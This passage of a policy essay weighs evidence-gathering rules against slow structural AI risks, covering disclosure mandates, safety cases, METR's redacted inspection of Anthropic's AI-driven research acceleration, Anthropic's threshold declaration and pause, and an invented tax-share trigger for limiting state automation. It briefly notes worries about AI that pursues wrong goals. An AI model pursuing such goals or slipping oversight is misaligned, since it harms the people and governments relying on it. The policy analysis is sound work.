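Social media is a closer parallel to slow AI risks than petrol or flu, because its suspected harms affect how people think and govern themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2025 essay that social media went much worse than self-driving cars. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and market forces arguably did too little to make companies serve the public. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for the difference. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the car's maker, but they can seldom trace teenage depression or political hatred to an algorithm. Societies have also had a century to develop safety standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

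The first reason is more troubling because better standards would not remove it. Researchers can pay some people to quit an app for a month, but they cannot learn from this what would happen if a whole society had never used it. The same difficulty will arise wherever AI changes institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will be more like social media than transport, and conclude that governments should start gathering evidence early.

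In December 2025, almost 20 years after Facebook opened to the general public, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, although researchers still disagreed about how much harm the platforms did. The law may prove to be a response to a false alarm, but it shows that a legislature could still restrict some of the world's richest companies after a long delay. Structural-risk theorists could answer that Australia did not need those companies to run its tax office or pay its pensions. They expect governments to depend on AI companies for such work, but the history of social media can't show whether they are right.

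The cases of lead and social media are a warning to normal-technology authors about the kind of proof they ask for. A rule that required tracing a slow harm to one product would have kept lead in petrol for many more years. These authors could adopt something like the *Ethyl* standard without giving up their liberal principle, because an elected legislature wrote the law and officials had to give reasons that a court could check.

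Structural-risk theorists cannot use the lead case as a precedent so easily. The rule on leaded petrol required refiners to change a recipe, whereas a rule about delegating decisions to AI could affect nearly every office in a country. It could also meet more public resistance, because many people want software to do their paperwork and nobody wanted lead in their blood. The EPA could measure lead with a blood test, and even the manufacturers agreed that large amounts were poisonous, so the scientific dispute was about whether the smaller amounts from car exhausts were harmful too. Structural-risk theorists have not yet identified an equivalent for AI, which would be a town or an agency where people had plainly lost their say by handing decisions to software and had then been unable to get it back.

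## Policies that produce evidence and fix in advance when to act

Governments that worry about slow AI risks have little data comparable to the blood tests that officials could order when they regulated leaded petrol. The first International AI Safety Report, written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a society that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm comes. The second edition, published in February 2026, explained that the dilemma persists because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess.

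The 2025 edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. A government can decide in advance what it will do if evidence of a risk appears, or it can require developers to show a model is safe before release. It can also pass an evidence-seeking policy, a rule meant mainly to produce information about risks.

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill in 2024, and he then commissioned a study of the problem. The resulting California Report on Frontier AI Policy (June 2025) accepted simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm already observed. It recommended disclosure, outside testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Fei-Fei Li, one of the study's leaders, had co-written the 2024 article that called for strong evidence before heavy commitments.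 The report's recommendations are compatible with that article's position because a duty to disclose commits a government to very little.

### Rules that make people find out

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label requirement is the second. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a label, because the label gives people information they lack.

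They propose 15 goals, all about process. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register their most advanced models, describe what the models are for, assess the risks, let outsiders assess those risks, and monitor what happens after release. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Officials would see these records in full, the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare one developer's precautions with another's. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, prompt incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

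Much of this, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, is also in Narayanan and Kapoor's programme for resilience. They put more weight on how people use AI, whereas most of the 15 goals concern the companies that build it.

The rule for acting early also shows how much a better warning system is worth. Suppose, as before, that early action costs 1, late action costs 2, the permanent loss is 100 and the chance of a usable warning is 50 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent should not act yet, because the threshold is 2 per cent. Waiting still has an expected cost of 0.01 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 100), or 0.51. Monitoring that raised the chance of a warning to 60 per cent would reduce that cost to about 0.41. She should therefore pay up to about 0.1 for the monitoring, a tenth of the cost of early action, even though she thinks the danger is too unlikely to justify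 acting now.

Casper and colleagues consider the objection that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. They answer that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good answer to this objection, though they are too quick to call the burden of paperwork "practically negligible". The burden is negligible for a company that spends billions on a model, but it could drive a small firm out of the market and add to the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

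The goal on monitoring after release is probably the most useful of the 15 for slow harms, because it covers AI's effects on its users. It was also among the least adopted. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union required reports on such monitoring.

### What the normal-technology authors signed

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* and expect much faster change. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. They write in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that some of them spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

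They agree that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine models during and at the end of training. They want legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also think it would be dangerous, and perhaps catastrophic, for a company to make very rapid progress in secret, so the public should learn quickly about AI's capabilities and safety incidents.

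All the signatories also think that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as government decision-making, a position that goes well beyond disclosure. Structural-risk theorists would welcome that, but for different reasons. The signatories worry about AI that makes mistakes or pursues the wrong goals, and the *AI 2027* authors add that people might sensibly hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is safe. Kulveit and colleagues would worry even if the AI were reliable and obedient.

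No structural-risk theorist helped write the statement, and Kulveit and colleagues would probably dispute its claim that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. So the statement is good evidence that normal-technology authors accept compulsory disclosure and audits, but it doesn't show that structural-risk theorists would consider these measures enough.

### Who should have to produce the evidence

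In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others went further and argued that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Developers would do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants.

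This reverses where Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof. Courts have a less drastic arrangement, in which a patient who sues a hospital for negligence has to prove her case, but the hospital has to hand over her medical records. Similarly, a government could keep the duty to justify any restriction while AI companies had a duty to produce the evidence.

The main argument for this is that developers have test results, records of failures and unreleased models, very little of which outsiders could reproduce at any price. Another is that companies have an incentive not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. A company that looks hard for dangers thus creates evidence against itself, which a company that never looks avoids.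 If every developer had to keep the same records, not looking would no longer be an advantage.

A safety case still wouldn't be much help with slow harms. A developer might show that its model refuses to help anyone build a weapon, but it could not show that citizens would keep as much influence as before if 10,000 offices used the model, because that depends on what the offices do.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

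METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, recently carried out roughly the kind of inspection that the joint statement called for, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

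The public cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. She points out that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a government owes its citizens reasons, and a government held to that standard can't do much with a conclusion whose reasons are secret.

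Still, the inspection was useful because it gave readers information they could not have learned from Anthropic's public documents alone. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) had judged that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was little evidence about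 the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A standing rule would be better than a subpoena because officials would not have to know what to ask for. Under Casper and colleagues' version, they would routinely receive the full documents. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is fair, at least as a reason not to publish. Nobody can take back a research method once rivals have read it, and structural-risk theorists, who fear competition, have little reason to want it to spread.

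### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

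On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

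The word "expect" allows the threshold to be met before the doubling is confirmed, which METR's figures suggest could take a long time. If METR's confidence interval is a rough guide to probability, and the two baselines are close enough to compare, the chance that progress had already doubled was about 40 per cent. If the interval kept its proportions, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above 2. A company that waited to observe the doubling with that much confidence would therefore declare it well after it had probably happened. A threshold that forecasts can meet is better for a danger that may get harder to control as it grows.

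It is also easier to abuse, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, made the forecast and announced the result itself. A company with more to lose could have lowered its forecast slightly to avoid meeting the threshold. Anthropic made its declaration in a filing for a share sale, where a misleading statement can bring lawsuits, so securities law may have encouraged candour as much as any AI law did.

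A threshold also needs a specified response. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary, alongside principles for legislation. Nobody could have predicted from the two conditions what the company would do or for how long. A legislature that wanted a trigger would have to specify the response in advance.

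### What the law now requires

Some disclosure is now mandatory. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe the redactions in general terms and keep the originals for five years. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

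These laws suit sudden harms better than slow ones. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a benefits office whose staff gradually stop overruling its software would never have such an incident to report.

### When there is no developer to question

If citizens slowly lose influence, the evidence is spread across the agencies that use AI. Each agency knows how many of its decisions are made by software, how often officials overrule the software, and how many staff could still do the work without it. Few agencies have any reason to publish this information.

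A legislature can order its own agencies to disclose whether people or AI make their decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's liberal principle is no reason to object, because a ministry has no right to automate its work in private. Firms have a claim to be left alone, but they already answer confidential government surveys about wages and investment, and a few questions about who makes decisions would add little to that burden.

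Because no event would mark the loss, a preset trigger has to depend on a measurement. One candidate comes from the structural-risk theorists' claim that states look after the people who fund them. Suppose that a country, invented here, adopts this rule:

1. **Baseline.** Over the past ten years, taxes on wages provided an average of 50 per cent of tax revenue, and a typical year was about 2 points above or below that.
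2. **Level.** The rule applies if the average over three years falls to 45 per cent or less.
3. **Response.** From the day the statistics office publishes such a figure, no agency may automate any more final decisions in policing, the courts or welfare unless the legislature votes to allow it.
4. **Review date.** Every five years, an outside panel examines whether the measure still shows what it was meant to show.

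Random variation is the easiest problem to deal with. If the yearly figures vary independently and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single year has a 0.6 per cent chance of falling to 45 by luck. Over 20 years, the chance of a false alarm is about 12 per cent. Using a three-year average reduces it to well under one in a thousand. In practice, the yearly figures aren't independent, because bad years cluster. Profits also usually fall further than wages in a recession, which could push labour's share up and hide a real decline.

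Changes in tax law distort the measure more. Suppose total revenue is 100, of which wages provide 50, and the government introduces a tax on AI companies that raises 12. Labour's share falls from 50 per cent to 44.6 per cent (50/112), and if it stays there the rule will apply, even though workers pay as much as before. The statistics office could avoid this by calculating what the old tax laws would have raised from today's economy.

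### Delay, manipulation and weakness

Averaging over three years removes noise but delays the warning. If labour's share falls steadily by 1 point a year, the average reaches 45 per cent in the sixth year. If the office needs another year to publish, the rule takes effect when the true share is 43 per cent, which is probably soon enough. But the rule could take effect too late if the fall starts at half a point and doubles every year.

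| Year | True share | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 41.2% |
| 6 | 18.5% | 31.8% |

The average passes 45 in the fifth year, and the office publishes it in the sixth, when the true share is below 20 per cent. A second trigger, such as any fall of 3 points in a single year, could catch this sooner, but chance alone would produce such a fall about one year in seven. It would be sensible to use the quick, noisy signal for a modest response, such as an inquiry and quarterly figures, and to keep the limit on automation for the slow, reliable one.

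People who dislike the response will try to manipulate the figure for labour's share of income. Owners of AI companies could take their profits as salaries, which would count as income from work. Even without manipulation, high pay for a few star workers could keep labour's share high, so the statistics office should also publish the share that goes to the lowest-paid 90% of workers. A government could abolish the office's independence, but the public would see it do so.

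The hardest problem is that the government meant to respond may already depend on the companies it would have to restrain. This is a reason to set the trigger level high, so that the rule takes effect while workers still fund nearly half the state and a strike or a lost election would still hurt. It is also a reason not to leave the response to a future vote, as the US Congress did with Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. A 2003 law required the president to propose a remedy if official projections showed general taxes covering more than a set share of Medicare's costs, by coincidence also 45 per cent. The first formal warning came in 2007. President George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal in 2008, but Congress did not pass it, and later warnings achieved no more. The invented rule is stronger because it takes effect unless the legislature votes to stop it, and citizens could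 ask a court to enforce it. However, no drafting can prevent a legislature under the influence of AI companies from repealing it.

Even a perfect measurement would show only that the state needs its workers less, and the dispute is over whether it would then neglect them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every figure and still see no problem. Until someone connects the indicator to a real loss of influence, it can justify only responses that would do little damage if the alarm proved false.

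### Responses that need little proof

The invented rule probably passes that test. It puts no one out of work, leaves existing software in place, does not restrict private firms and can be ended by one vote. Agencies would forgo the money they could have saved by automating more, but that cost seems modest in policing and the courts, where a lost human check might be very hard to restore.

An annual drill would cost even less. For two days a year, an agency would switch off its decision software and do the work by hand, using less than 1 per cent of staff time in a 220-day working year. The agency would learn whether its staff could still manage without the software, and the practice would help them keep their skills. If they did worse each year, that would be evidence of growing dependence.

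A pause like Anthropic's is also reversible, and because it is voluntary, the state doesn't have to justify limiting anyone's freedom. But it is weak protection because the company can end it at any time. It suits dangers that a developer can fix, such as poor security, but a few weeks or months would make little difference to a legislature that needs years to learn how its own agencies use AI.

The two camps could still disagree about how long a mild rule should last. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about emergency powers that outlive the emergency, so they have reason to want every restriction to lapse unless lawmakers renew it. Structural-risk theorists could reply that a weakened legislature would let a protection lapse just when people needed it. Lawmakers could let restrictions on what private people and firms may build expire after a few years, but keep limits on how far the state may automate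 its own power over citizens in force until repealed.
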